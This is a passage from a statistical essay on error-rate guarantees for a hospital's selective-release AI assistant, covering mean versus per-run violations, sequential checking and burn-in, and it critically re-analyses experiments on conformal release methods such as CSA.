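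Statisticians have studied this effect in multiple testing. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the false discovery proportion can vary widely around its mean when the test statistics are correlated. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) credits Mei and colleagues with showing that weak dependence can change the variance of the proportion even where it does not affect the mean in large samples. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) describes a model in which all pairs of test statistics have the same correlation. Even if that correlation tends to zero as the number of tests grows, the proportion can approach its mean arbitrarily slowly.

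Dependence within the calibration set can also make the true error rate more variable. Ramos and colleagues consider calibration data that come in clusters of nearly identical cases and show that, if the scores within each cluster are identical, the effective sample size is the number of clusters. If the hospital's 990 calibration questions are 99 questions that ten clinicians each asked in the same words, the set is equivalent to 99 independent questions. At a 5% target, the standard deviation of the true error rate is then 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.7.

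Drift that looks modest, whether a gradual change in the cases or in the model, can have a large effect. In an example by Ramos and colleagues, the score is the size of a normally distributed prediction error. If the errors become 10% more spread out after calibration, coverage drops from 90% to about 87%, so the error rate rises from 10% to about 13%. With a thousand calibration cases, this increase is more than three times the standard deviation due to calibration luck. If every run drifts this way, the mean also exceeds the target, and anyone who measures it will notice. But if the errors become more spread out in half of the runs and less spread out in the other half, the mean stays close to 10% while half of the runs have error rates near 13%.

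The hospital could adjust for a known change in its patients by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This corrects the mean, but the outcome then depends more on chance because it is based on fewer cases. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the original data and 1% of the new population. In his bound on the error rate for a given calibration set, the main term is roughly what it would be for a set one-fifth the size.

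Feedback arises when earlier outcomes influence later ones. With weekly retraining, for example, an early mistake may make similar mistakes more likely. As a simple model, suppose the chance that the next released answer is wrong is always

(1 + errors so far) / (20 + releases so far).

The first answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Each error raises the chance of further errors, and each correct answer lowers it slightly. These changes balance when averaged over all runs, so the expected risk is exactly 5% at every step. Each run's risk nevertheless settles at its own level, and these levels have a Beta(1, 19) distribution. About 38% of runs settle above 5% and 14% settle above 10%, and further releases do not bring their risk back down to 5%.

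Feedback can also affect how many answers are released. Suppose each answer has a 4% chance of being wrong and the hospital permanently switches the assistant off after its first error. Each run then has one error and releases 25 answers on average, so the error rate pooled across runs is 4%. But 54% of runs finish above 5%, because their error comes among the first nineteen releases and no correct answers follow to lower the rate. Caution after an error leaves the runs that began badly with a high error rate, while the runs that began well keep releasing and contribute most of the answers in the pooled rate. Averaging the runs' own error rates gives 13%, which would reveal the problem here.

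### Few violations and a bad mean

The mean can also exceed the target when most runs comply. Suppose 2% of released answers are wrong in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, a faulty update corrupts dosage calculations without lowering the confidence scores, so 80% of released answers are wrong. Only one run in twenty violates the target, but the mean error rate is 5.9%.

The previous section showed that neither a bound on the mean nor a bound on the violation probability implies the other. In the violation probability, a run at 5.1% counts the same as a run at 80%. The mean depends on the size of each excess, but good runs can cancel bad ones. An exercise in Hemerik's *Multiple Testing* (2026) gives a special case in which one does imply the other. If the rates are symmetric around their mean and at least half of the runs comply, then the mean complies too, because the mean and the median coincide.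 The implication can fail when the rates have a long upper tail, as with the faulty update, and Hemerik notes that false discovery proportions are often skewed this way.

*Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* argues that researchers can interpret only the proportion in their own study, so the expected proportion is useful only when the actual proportion stays close to it. The paper still gives the mean a role, since it is simpler to control and, at the time of writing, had better-developed methods. The first argument matters more for the hospital because its contract applies to one run. But a limit on the violation probability alone would allow the faulty update, which is far worse for patients than nine runs at 5.5%.

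One tail measure, the value at risk at 90%, is the error rate that 90% of runs stay at or below. Requiring it to be at most 5% is the same as limiting the violation probability to 10%. Another, the conditional value at risk at 90%, is the mean error rate of the worst tenth of runs, so it accounts for the size of the worst failures.

| Final error rates | Mean | Runs above 5% | Mean of the worst tenth |
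|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of runs at 5.5%, 10% refuse | 4.95% | 90% | 5.5% |
| 50% at 10%, 50% refuse | 5.0% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% at 6%, 20% at 1% (guideline) | 5.0% | 80% | 6% |
| Self-reinforcing errors | 5.0% | 38% | 16% |
| 95% at 2%, 5% at 80% (faulty update) | 5.9% | 5% | 41% |

If the mean of the worst tenth of runs is at most 5%, the other two criteria are also met. The overall mean cannexceed the mean of the worst tenth. And if more than a tenth of runs exceeded 5%, the worst tenth would consist entirely of such runs, so its mean would exceed 5% too. None of the five systems in the table meets the worst-tenth criterion.

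The data are hard to get. With 100 replications, an estimate for the worst tenth rests on ten runs, and the hospital has only one run. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* offers finite-sample guarantees for both tail measures, but it applies them to the losses of individual cases. This adds little information when verdicts are pass-or-fail, because the conditional value at risk is ten times the error rate as long as the error rate is below 10%. If 5% of answers are wrong, for example, the worst tenth of answers contains all of the errors and has an error rate of 50%.

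### When the gap closes

Another of Hemerik's exercises gives conditions under which the mean and the single run agree. For the hospital, the conditions are that the cases are independent draws from one population and the threshold is fixed. By the law of large numbers, errors per question and releases per question each converge to a constant as the number of questions grows. Their ratio, the error rate among released answers, therefore converges to a constant c, the same in every run with that threshold. If c is below the target, the share of violating runs tends to zero.

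If c equals the target exactly, leaving no margin, about half of the runs finish above the target however many answers they release, although the excess shrinks as they release more. Basu and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials of 5,000 independent tests each, controlling the mean false discovery proportion at 10%. The proportion exceeded 10% in roughly half of the trials.

When the true error rate is below the 5% target, the hospital's chance of finishing above the target falls as the number of releases grows. At a true error rate of 4.5%, this chance is 29% after 100 releases, 20% after 1,000 and 0.8% after 10,000. Doubling the margin between the true error rate and the target cuts the number of releases needed for a given level of protection to roughly a quarter. Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 4,700 releases at a true error rate of 4.5%, but only about 1,000 at 4%.

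The fixed threshold's true error rate must also be below the target in this particular run, and that rate depends on the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues account for this by using the Beta law to choose a stricter nominal target. With 999 calibration questions and errors measured per question, aiming for 4.1% instead of 5% reduces the share of calibration sets that give a true error rate above 5% from about 48% to about 8%.

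Independence is the hardest condition for the hospital to check. In the guideline example, answers within any one run are independent, and only a comparison between runs shows that the error rate is 6% in some and 1% in others. A hospital that records 1% over a long period can be confident about its past answers, but it cannot tell from its log how often the same system would have had a 6% error rate.

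## Why checking at every step raises the chance of a violation

The previous section judged each run by the error rate at its end. The hospital's contract applies throughout the run, so this section judges each run by its running maximum, the highest running error rate it reaches at any point. Suppose each released answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. After 1,000 releases, about 5% of runs are above the 5% target, but about 79% have been above it at some point.

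The gap can be large in experiments too. Khosravi and Huo ran their method, with a 40% target, on a mathematics model that kept training between batches of problems. The final error rate was 32.2%, but the highest running rate in any of the twenty runs was 57.7%, even excluding the first 500 releases of each run.

### The first nineteen releases

Under a continuous 5% cap, any error among the first 19 releases is a violation, as noted in the first section. If the true error rate is 4%, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.96^19, or 54%. The chance is 44% at a true rate of 3% and 17% at 1%.

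Later errors add to these figures. To stay within the target, a run must not have its second error before release 40, its third before release 60, and so on. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, show that the total chance of the running error rate ever reaching a level c is at most p/c, where p is the true error rate. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment, so covering the whole run does not loosen it. The errors must be exchangeable but need not be independent.

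For a true rate of 4% and a 5% target, the limit is 80%. If errors are independent, this is the exact probability, which one can see by reading a very long run backwards:

1. Far into the run, the running error rate is practically 4%.
2. Each step backwards removes one answer from the average. Given the number of errors so far, the removed answer is equally likely to be any of those released, so on average the rate stays the same.
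3. The rate rises only when the removed answer was correct, and it then rises so little that it cannot jump over 5%. From 1 error in 21 releases, for example, it moves to 1 in 20.
4. Stop as soon as the rate is 5%. If that never happens, the reading ends at the very first answer, which must have been correct, with a rate of 0%.
5. Since the average never changes, 4% = 5% × P, where P is the chance of reaching 5%. So P is 80%.

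A few of these runs reach 5% without going above it. For a true rate p, the chance of going above 5% is 19p/(1 − p), which is 79% when p is 4% and 59% when p is 3%. The backward argument also applies to higher levels. With a true rate of 4%, 40% of runs reach a running rate of 10% at some point, and 20% of runs reach 20%.

The assistant would need a true error rate of about 0.5% to have a 90% chance of never exceeding the contract's 5% limit. The hospital could improve its odds by starting with a much stricter threshold, because 100 correct answers in a row leave room for five errors. But this only helps if the first few answers are almost perfect. A system with an error rate near the permitted rate cannot promise with high confidence to stay within the exact target from its first release. A usable guarantee has to ignore an initial stretch of releases (burn-in), allow a margin above the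 target (slack), or limit the true risk of the threshold instead of the errors that have occurred.

### What a burn-in of 500 releases achieves

If the true error rate is below the target, violations eventually stop. *On the last time and the number of times an estimator is more than ε from its target value* (Hjort and Fenstad, 1991) studies when an average last leaves a given band around its true value. This last time is finite with probability one, and the paper approximates its distribution by treating the accumulated errors as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

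The hospital cares only about rates that are too high. Hjort and Fenstad credit Robbins, Siegmund and Wendel with solving this one-sided case in 1968. The chance that the running error rate exceeds the target at release m or at any later release is approximately

2 · (1 − Φ(g·√m / σ)),

where g is the distance from the true rate p up to the target, σ is √(p(1 − p)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is twice the chance of being above the target at release m itself.

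The table applies the formula with m = 500. Errors in the first 500 releases count towards the running rate, but violations count only from release 500 onwards. The last column replaces the approximation with an exact calculation, which combines the binomial distribution of errors at release 500 with the chance of a later crossing from each possible count. All figures assume independent errors and a run that never ends.

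| True error rate | Ever above 5%, no burn-in | Above 5% after 500 releases, by the formula | The same, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 79% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the burn-in, a system at 3% is fairly safe, but a system at 4% still has a one-in-four chance of a violation. A burn-in of 1,000 releases lowers that chance to 11%, and one of 2,000 lowers it to 2%. The burn-in doesn't help a system exactly at the target in the long run. Even if such a system stops after 10,000 releases, it has more than a 90% chance of a violation.

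With a burn-in, checking continuously is not much more demanding than checking once. If the true rate is 4%, it takes about 1,000 releases to bring the chance of a violation at a single check down to 5%, and about 1,500 to do the same for the chance of at least one violation across all later checks.

But a burn-in can hide what the contract was meant to prevent. If 20 of the first 100 answers are wrong and only 5 of the next 400, the rate at release 500 is exactly 5% and no violation is counted. The length of the burn-in also affects the highest running rate that an experiment reports. On US medical licensing questions, Khosravi and Huo found a maximum of 14.9% with a burn-in of 100 releases, 12.4% with 500 and 12.0% with 1,000. The final rate was 11.4% in each case.

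### A system exactly at the target

The running rate of a system whose true error rate equals the target converges to the target, but it keeps crossing it. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far it strays. With probability one, the largest excesses above the target are, in the long run, about

σ · √(2 · log log T / T)

after T releases, where log is the natural logarithm. Excesses close to this size keep recurring for as long as the run continues. With a 5% target, the formula gives 0.46 percentage points at 10,000 releases and 0.05 points at a million. The number of surplus errors grows, however, from about 46 to about 500.

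These crossings are unevenly spread. The arcsine law, another classical result, implies that about a fifth of long runs spend more than 90% of their length above the target. A hospital in one of these runs would nearly always see a rate slightly above the target, even though the system is no worse than in any other run.

When the true rate is below the target, the same law explains why the crossings end. The fluctuations around the true rate shrink, and from some point on they are too small to reach the target.

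### Repeated looks in clinical trials

The hospital could allow for the usual statistical margin of error by raising an alarm only if the running rate is above 5% plus 1.645·σ/√T, the one-sided 95% limit. If the true rate is exactly 5%, each check then has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm over many checks is much higher.

Medical statisticians worked through this problem decades ago. In a clinical trial, data accumulate patient by patient, and investigators want to stop early if one treatment is clearly better. If they run a significance test at the 5% level every time they look, they get more than one opportunity to find a difference that does not exist. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated by how much this raises the risk, for example the probability of a significant result somewhere in the first 50 tests. Pocock (1978), in *Size of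 cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the chance of at least one significant result when two treatments are equally good:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

The chance rises more slowly than it would for independent tests, where ten looks would already give 40%, because successive looks share most of their data. But it still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

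Trial statisticians correct for this by making each test stricter. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, Pocock set the significance level for each test at 1.58% for five planned looks and 1.06% for ten. He applied the five-look rule to a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations. At the fifth look, the difference in tumour response was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.58% level, so the result was "interesting but inconclusive". McPherson had published almost the same ten-look threshold, 1.07%, in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

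*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the current guidance on reporting randomised trials, still warns that repeated looks at the data raise the false-positive rate. It gives a rate of about 19% for five looks, but that is Pocock's figure for ten. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives the same warning about website experiments, where testing after every observation raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 26.1%.

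Pocock's correction requires knowing the number of looks in advance. The hospital gets a verdict after every answer and may have no planned end date, so the last row of the table applies to it.

### How much slack is enough

The last row follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The ordinary margin of error shrinks like 1/√T, but the largest deviations shrink slightly more slowly, so one eventually exceeds the margin. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes that an interval designed for one fixed time can contain the true mean throughout a simulated run, even though it is certain to miss the mean infinitely often in any run that continues forever. The absence of misses so far is therefore no evidence that the margin is wide enough.

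A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. Its width shows how much slack continuous checking needs. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) uses the law of the iterated logarithm to show that the width cannot shrink faster than √(log log T / T). *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) constructs a sequence that attains this limit, including the constant. In the long run, its half-width equals the excursion size in the formula above.

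The extra width compared with a fixed-time margin grows extremely slowly. The factor √(2 · log log T) is 2.1 at 10,000 releases and 2.3 at a million, and it would take about 10^39 releases to reach 3. All moments share one allowance for failure, so a bound that is tighter late in the run has to be looser early on. For this reason, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* suggests that bounds that eventually shrink more slowly may work better in practice. If the run has a known maximum length, the operator does not need a bound that holds indefinitely. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs bounds that stay close to the best fixed-time bound over a chosen range of sample sizes. A hospital with a one-year contract could use such a range.

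Slack can be large early in a run. Khosravi and Huo's theorem leaves the constants in its slack unspecified, but with δ = 10% and no drift, the steps of their proof imply about 8 percentage points after 500 releases and about 2 points after 10,000. On the hospital's contract, this slack would allow an error rate of about 13% at release 500, and with that δ the guarantee covers only 80% of runs. The mathematics run that reached 57.7% was 17.7 points above its target but did not count as a violation because their rule for that experiment included slack, which must have been considerably larger than 8 points.

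If the true error rate is known to be below the target, a much smaller allowance is enough. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, 2018) bounds the chance that a random process ever crosses a straight line. Suppose the contract permitted errors on 5% of released answers plus five further errors over the whole run. By a bound of this kind, a system with a true error rate of 4% has at most about a 10% chance of ever breaking the contract, and a system with a true rate of 3% has a chance below 1%. The five extra errors raise the permitted error rate by 5 percentage points after 100 releases, but by only half a point after 1,000. A system with a true rate of exactly 5% would eventually break the contract, however many extra errors the contract permitted.

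### When one failure is already a violation

Some errors are serious enough that a single one is a violation, such as an answer that recommends a lethal dose. If each decision has a chance p of such a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one violation is 10% after 100 decisions, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. To keep it below 5% over 10,000 decisions, p must be about five in a million. Later successes cannot undo such a violation, although they can bring down an error rate. The same problem occurs over a shorter run in the first nineteen releases under the 5% contract.

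Dependence between decisions can greatly change the chance of at least one failure. Suppose that 1% of possible runs contain a defect that makes a tenth of all answers dangerous, while the other runs contain no dangerous answers. The average chance of failure per decision is still one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 decisions is 1%, compared with 63% under independence. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but a run with the defect has about 100. Positive dependence concentrates failures in fewer runs, which is better for most operators but much worse for those whose runs have the defect.

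Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one failure. If exactly one answer in every block of 1,000 is dangerous, at a random position, each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, but every block is certain to contain a failure. An average chance of p per decision therefore guarantees only that the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is at most n·p. If the chance of failure at every decision is at most p given everything that happened before it, then 1 − (1 − p)^n is a valid upper limit whatever the dependence, because each decision avoids failure with probability at least 1 − p.

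The distinction matters even more when harm requires several things to go wrong together. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study how likely an AI agent is to complete a dangerous task by passing a series of milestones that evaluators have tested separately. In one example, every attempt in a campaign succeeds if a hidden cause is present and fails if it is absent. If the cause is present in 1% of campaigns, an attempt at either of two milestones succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a completion probability of 0.01%, but the true probability is 1%. Their risk bound therefore requires a cap on the chance of success after every possible history, and they point out that testing milestones separately does not check this condition.

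A hospital makes the same calculation when it relies on a pharmacist to catch the assistant's dosing errors. If the assistant gets 1% of doses wrong and the pharmacist misses 1% of wrong doses, one patient in 10,000 receives a wrong dose. But if the assistant's errors mostly involve new drugs that the pharmacist also doesn't know well, close to one patient in 100 could receive a wrong dose.

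## What experiments found when they counted violating runs

The calculations so far used invented runs or assumed independent errors. Khosravi and Huo measured how often ten actual release methods exceeded their targets in three experiments. In some cases a method met its target on average while most or all of its runs violated it. More often the mean was above the target too. Some of the counts depend heavily on the rule used to count violations.

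Five of the ten methods are simple rules or aim only at a long-run average: releasing everything, a fixed threshold, a heuristic called naive tuning, ACI, and SAOCP, a later relative of ACI. Three others choose a threshold from calibration data before the run: conformal risk control, Learn then Test, and conformal factuality, a method for language models. The ninth, NEX-Conf, reweights its calibration data to allow for change over time. The tenth is the paper's own method, Conformal Selective Acting (CSA), which tests candidate thresholds on the incoming verdicts and uses the loosest one that has passed.

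### The three experiments

The first experiment replayed recorded answers to eight benchmarks, including MedQA (US medical licensing questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CaseHOLD (US case law). The models got between 5% and 34% of the questions wrong. With six targets per benchmark and ten runs per target, each method had 480 runs. Neither CSA nor conformal risk control had any violating runs, but conformal risk control refused in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and target. NEX-Conf violated the target in 142 runs, and each of the five simpler methods had violations in 32 to 34 of the 48 combinations.

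The second experiment applied the live set-up from the first section to five models, and each model trained further on its own answers that passed the verifier. Khosravi and Huo reshuffled the resulting 10,300 answers into 20 runs per model. CSA again had no violations by their count, and it released between 52% and 91% of answers.

The third experiment tested whether the order of the questions matters. Khosravi and Huo used confidence scores to rearrange recorded MedQA and GSM8K questions, for example by putting easy questions before hard ones. They call all sixteen combinations of ordering and target "adversarial", although three use a plain random order.

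The table covers four of the five live models, since the fifth had a different counting rule, and all sixteen orderings.

| Method | Live models: violating runs (of 80) | Live models: lowest share released | Orderings: violating runs (of 160) | Orderings: combinations refused (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 | 52% | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 0 | 3% | 36 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 0 | 14% | 40 | 10 |
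| Conformal factuality | 1 | 26% | 51 | 8 |
| NEX-Conf | 13 | 80% | 99 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold | 22 | 66% | 136 | 0 |
| ACI | 60 | 91% | 135 | 0 |
| SAOCP | 61 | 90% | 131 | 0 |
| Release everything | 67 | 100% | 160 | 0 |
| Naive tuning | 69 | 87% | 81 | 0 |

The order of the questions matters most for the three methods that calibrate in advance. Together they had one violation on the live models, where the questions were replayed in random order. In the third experiment, which rearranged the questions, Learn then Test released answers in only six combinations, and in four of those every run violated the target. Its guarantee assumes that later questions resemble the calibration questions, which was no longer true after the rearrangement.

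### Violations with a compliant mean

For the main comparison in their first experiment, Khosravi and Huo selected one target per benchmark. The five simpler methods violated these targets in all ten runs on all eight benchmarks, a total of 40 combinations of method and benchmark. In 30 of these combinations, the mean final error rate was also above the target. For example, ACI on MedQA averaged 23.2% against a target of 20%, which anyone who checked the mean would have noticed. The mean equalled the target to the nearest tenth of a point in six other combinations and was below it in only four, all on GSM8K.

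ACI's result on MedQA is also less of a failure than it looks, because ACI limits errors as a share of all questions, including those it doesn't answer. Since it answered about 75% of the questions, its errors came to about 17% of the total, which is within the target.

The next table lists cases from the first two experiments in which the mean did comply.

| Data | Method | Target | Mean final error rate | Violating runs |
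|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, recorded | ACI | 5% | 4.8% | 10 of 10 |
| CaseHOLD, live | Naive tuning | 35% | 34.3% | 20 of 20 |
| HEAD-QA (Spanish health exam), live | Fixed threshold | 25% | 24.0% | 15 of 20 |
| MATH (competition mathematics), live | Fixed threshold | 40% | 34.6% | 12 of 20 |
| HEAD-QA, live | Release everything | 30% | 28.5% | 7 of 20 |
| MedQA, live | NEX-Conf | 25% | 23.6% | 6 of 20 |

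Apart from the MATH case, the means are all within 1.5 points of the target. The formula in the previous section approximates the chance that a system with a constant error rate exceeds its target after the first 500 releases. On HEAD-QA, it gives 46% for releasing everything and 60% for the fixed threshold, while Khosravi and Huo counted violations in 7 of 20 runs and 15 of 20 runs respectively. On live MedQA, where a fixed threshold averaged 22.5% against a target of 25%, the formula gives 18%, and 2 of 20 runs violated the target. Most of these violations therefore look like ordinary fluctuation in systems that operate very close to their limit.

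The same applies to ACI on GSM8K. A system with a constant error rate of 4.8% has about an 83% chance of going above 5% after 500 releases, so ten violations in ten runs could be due to chance. Nearly every run would breach the hospital's contract, but the error rate could exceed the limit only slightly and briefly.

For MATH, the formula gives about a 1% chance of exceeding 40% after 500 releases at a constant 34.6%, but Khosravi and Huo counted 12 violations in 20 runs.

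In a test where the verifier checked only a random share of the answers, some CSA runs also exceeded the 40% target error rate while the mean stayed below it. When the verifier checked every answer, the mean error rate was 30.7% and 1 of 20 runs violated the target. When it checked a tenth of the answers, the mean fell to 17.8% but the number of violating runs rose to 6, so an operator who compared only the means would conclude that less checking had made the system safer.

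### Two rules for counting violations

In most of the experiments, a run counts as violating if its running error rate exceeds the target at any time after the first 500 releases. For the live MATH model, the rule added slack to the target, so CSA's peak of 57.7% did not count as a violation. The total of no violations in 100 live runs therefore combines 80 runs under the strict rule with 20 under the looser one, and applying the strict rule to all 100 would give at least one violation. The error rates of Learn then Test and conformal factuality stayed below 40% in all their MATH runs after the first 500 releases, so neither method had violations under either rule, but they released only about 6% of answers.

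Even the looser rule does not explain the fixed threshold's results. If the allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of releases and is large enough to cover CSA's peak after the burn-in, it would still be about 8 points at the end of the fixed threshold's runs, after roughly 2,500 releases. The fixed threshold never exceeded the target by more than 4.4 points, so none of its runs should have been counted as violating, but 12 were.

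The burn-in is also doubtful. On MATH, the running rate of the rule that releases everything peaked at 59.3%. The 800 recorded answers contain about 410 errors, so after 500 releases in random order the running rate should be close to 51.2%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The observed peak is almost six standard deviations higher. Peaks of this size would be unremarkable with a much shorter burn-in. The 12 violations in 20 runs are therefore the least reliable entry in the table above, and the 57.7% peak warrants the same caution.

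A burn-in measured in releases also favours methods that release little. On TAT-QA, a benchmark of 565 questions about financial tables, CSA released about half of the answers, so it needed nearly two passes through the question set to reach 500 releases. By then its running rate reflected every question it would release at that threshold, and later passes could hardly change it. The rule that releases everything reached 500 releases before the end of its first pass.

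### Refusals within the averages

The claim that CSA alone avoids violations and still releases answers in every case holds only for the targets in the main comparisons. CSA refused in 15 of the 48 combinations in the first experiment and 9 of the 16 in the third. On live HEAD-QA, it released no answers at targets of 20% and 25%.

The choice of targets matters here. Khosravi and Huo say they chose, for each benchmark, the smallest target at which the three methods that calibrate in advance did not all refuse. But on HEAD-QA and on ARC, a set of science exam questions, all three refused at the chosen target, which was instead the smallest at which CSA released anything.

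Refusing can be the right decision when no threshold is safe, and Khosravi and Huo present CSA's refusals this way. For live HEAD-QA, they argue that no method with a path-wise guarantee can release answers when the model's overall error rate is above the target. But on live MedQA, CSA released 52% of answers even though the overall error rate was 28.7% and the target was 25%. On HEAD-QA, the fixed threshold ended with an error rate of 24.0%, so at least one threshold met the 25% target. The margin was probably too small for CSA to confirm this.

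Refusals also lower the mean error rates of the three methods that calibrate in advance. On live CaseHOLD, conformal risk control released 9.9% of answers on average with a mean error rate of 4.3%. The fixed threshold released 66.1% with an error rate of 28.4%. Conformal risk control's release rate and error rate are both 15% of the fixed threshold's. Both rates are 40% of the fixed threshold's for Learn then Test and about 50% for conformal factuality.

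The simplest explanation is that conformal risk control released answers in 3 of the 20 runs, Learn then Test in 8 and conformal factuality in 10, all with about the same threshold as the fixed rule, and that they released none in the rest. If so, conformal risk control had an error rate of 0% in 17 runs and about 28% in 3, and no run was close to 4.3%. Every run would still be below the 35% target, but the difference would matter a great deal to an operator who expected 4.3%.

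The third experiment has the same problem on a larger scale. CSA had the lowest mean error rate of all methods, 3.2% over the sixteen combinations, but nine of the sixteen values are zero because of refusals. The other seven average about 7%.

### What reshuffling leaves out

Within each benchmark, all ten runs used the same model, the same recorded answers and the same split between calibration and evaluation questions. Each run went through the evaluation questions thirty times in a different random order. The violation count therefore measures how much the order matters for one set of answers. It does not measure the effect of which questions were chosen for calibration, a main source of variation between runs, as discussed in the third section.

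Khosravi and Huo examined that luck separately, in the test the first section described for science questions, which used eleven divisions of the data. On two other benchmarks, CSA's final error rate ranged from 11.1% to 13.3% on MedQA with a target of 20%, and from 2.2% to 3.0% on GSM8K with a target of 5%. These final rates are reassuring, but they were measured after thirty passes and do not show how high the running rate went before then. Khosravi and Huo also repeated the MedQA and GSM8K tests with a different model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and again counted no violations for CSA at any of twelve combinations of benchmark and target.

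The live experiments leave out more, because reshuffling does not repeat the model's updates. It also breaks up bad stretches, so if an update had made the model worse for 300 questions in a row, the shuffled runs would spread those errors over the whole period. A bad stretch after an update is one of the main risks for a hospital that updates its model weekly, and reshuffling cannot measure it, however many runs are added to the 20.

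### How much ten or twenty runs can show

Suppose that the runs are independent and each has the same violation probability p. The chance of no violations in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs the bound is 26%, and for twenty it is 14%. Even if CSA violated the target in a quarter of all possible orderings, ten runs would show no violations about 6% of the time.

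At the setting Khosravi and Huo used, CSA's theorem guarantees only an 80% chance that a run has no violations. Ten clean runs are too few to confirm even that with 95% confidence, which takes 14. At the same confidence level, it takes 29 clean runs to show that the violation probability is below 10%, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%.

When some runs violate, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval from the same binomial calculation. For 12 violating runs out of 20, the two-sided 95% interval is 36% to 81%. CSA with a partial verifier had 6 violating runs out of 20, which gives an interval of 12% to 54% and is compatible with the 20% that the theorem allows.

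Pooling runs from different benchmarks narrows the interval but changes its meaning. No violations in 480 runs would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the average violation probability over these particular benchmarks and targets. The probability for a single combination of benchmark and target could be much higher. The 480 runs also include 150 in which CSA refused, so no violation was possible in those runs.

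*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, which uses simulated ride-hailing data, shows how to report such counts. Its method made an unsafe choice in 2 of 3,571 selections, with an upper bound of 0.2%. A simpler rule that relied on point estimates made unsafe choices in 755 of 4,722 selections, or 16%, with an upper bound of 16.9%. The paper separately reports that its method made no selection in about 26% of replications, compared with under 2% for the simpler rule. The experimenters also fixed the questions and tests before the runs. The figures combine many simulated settings, so these bounds too apply to an average over settings.

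### Thresholds without a certificate

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) redrew the calibration set in every trial. They studied systems that detect machine faults from sound and systems that detect AI-generated images. Both accept an input if its risk score is low enough, and an error is an accepted input that is actually a fault or a fake.

They compared four ways to choose the threshold. The first, which they call naive and describe as common in practice, takes the loosest threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is within the target. The other three add an upper confidence bound, as in the method of Bates and colleagues. One uses Hoeffding's bound, one uses the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, and one uses a newer bound based on betting. All three allow a failure probability of δ = 10%. A trial counts as a violation if the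 error rate among accepted test cases exceeds the target by any amount.

On synthetic data with 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, the naive threshold violated the target in 49%, 73% and 70% of trials, depending on how common errors were in the data. On real data, it did so in up to 68% of random splits. The share can be well over half because the naive rule checks up to 200 thresholds and picks the loosest one that meets the target on the calibration set, which tends to be one that met it by chance.

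Zhou and Wang report the share of runs that violated the target but not the mean error rates, so their results do not show whether the mean was within the target. They do show that a calibration error rate within the target is weak evidence that a single deployment will stay within it.

All three confidence bounds held when the calibration and test cases came from the same random split. In these trials, Zhou and Wang counted no violations in 2,700 synthetic runs, 2 in 900 runs with several groups of data, and 2 in 3,000 runs with real scores. Many of these runs released nothing. At a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound needs at least 1,520 accepted calibration cases with no errors to yield a usable threshold, while the exact binomial bound needs 149. With 200 calibration cases, the Hoeffding bound therefore yields no threshold, even with a perfect detector. At a 10% target, on the data with the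 fewest errors, the exact bound accepted 54.5% of cases on average, while the Hoeffding bound accepted none.

The guarantee failed when calibration and test data came from different groups. Zhou and Wang created six groups of synthetic data with different error rates, calibrated on three and tested on the other three. With a 10% target, the exact binomial bound led to violations in 27% of trials (95% interval 19% to 37%), compared with none when they mixed all six groups before splitting. With a 20% target, the share was 30%. Both intervals exclude the permitted violation rate of 10%. With a 5% target, the share was 11%, which is compatible with the permitted rate. Because the bounds had held on the same data under random splits, the cause must be the difference between the groups rather than a mistake in the bounds or the code.

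For the image detector, violations depended almost entirely on which generators were in the test set. The fakes came from seven image generators, and each trial held out three of them for testing. With a 20% target, the exact bound led to no violations when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. With two of them, it led to violations in 21% of trials, and with all three, in every trial. A random draw selects all three only once in 35 times, so this case hardly affects the overall violation share. An operator whose users favour those three generators would still exceed the target every time.

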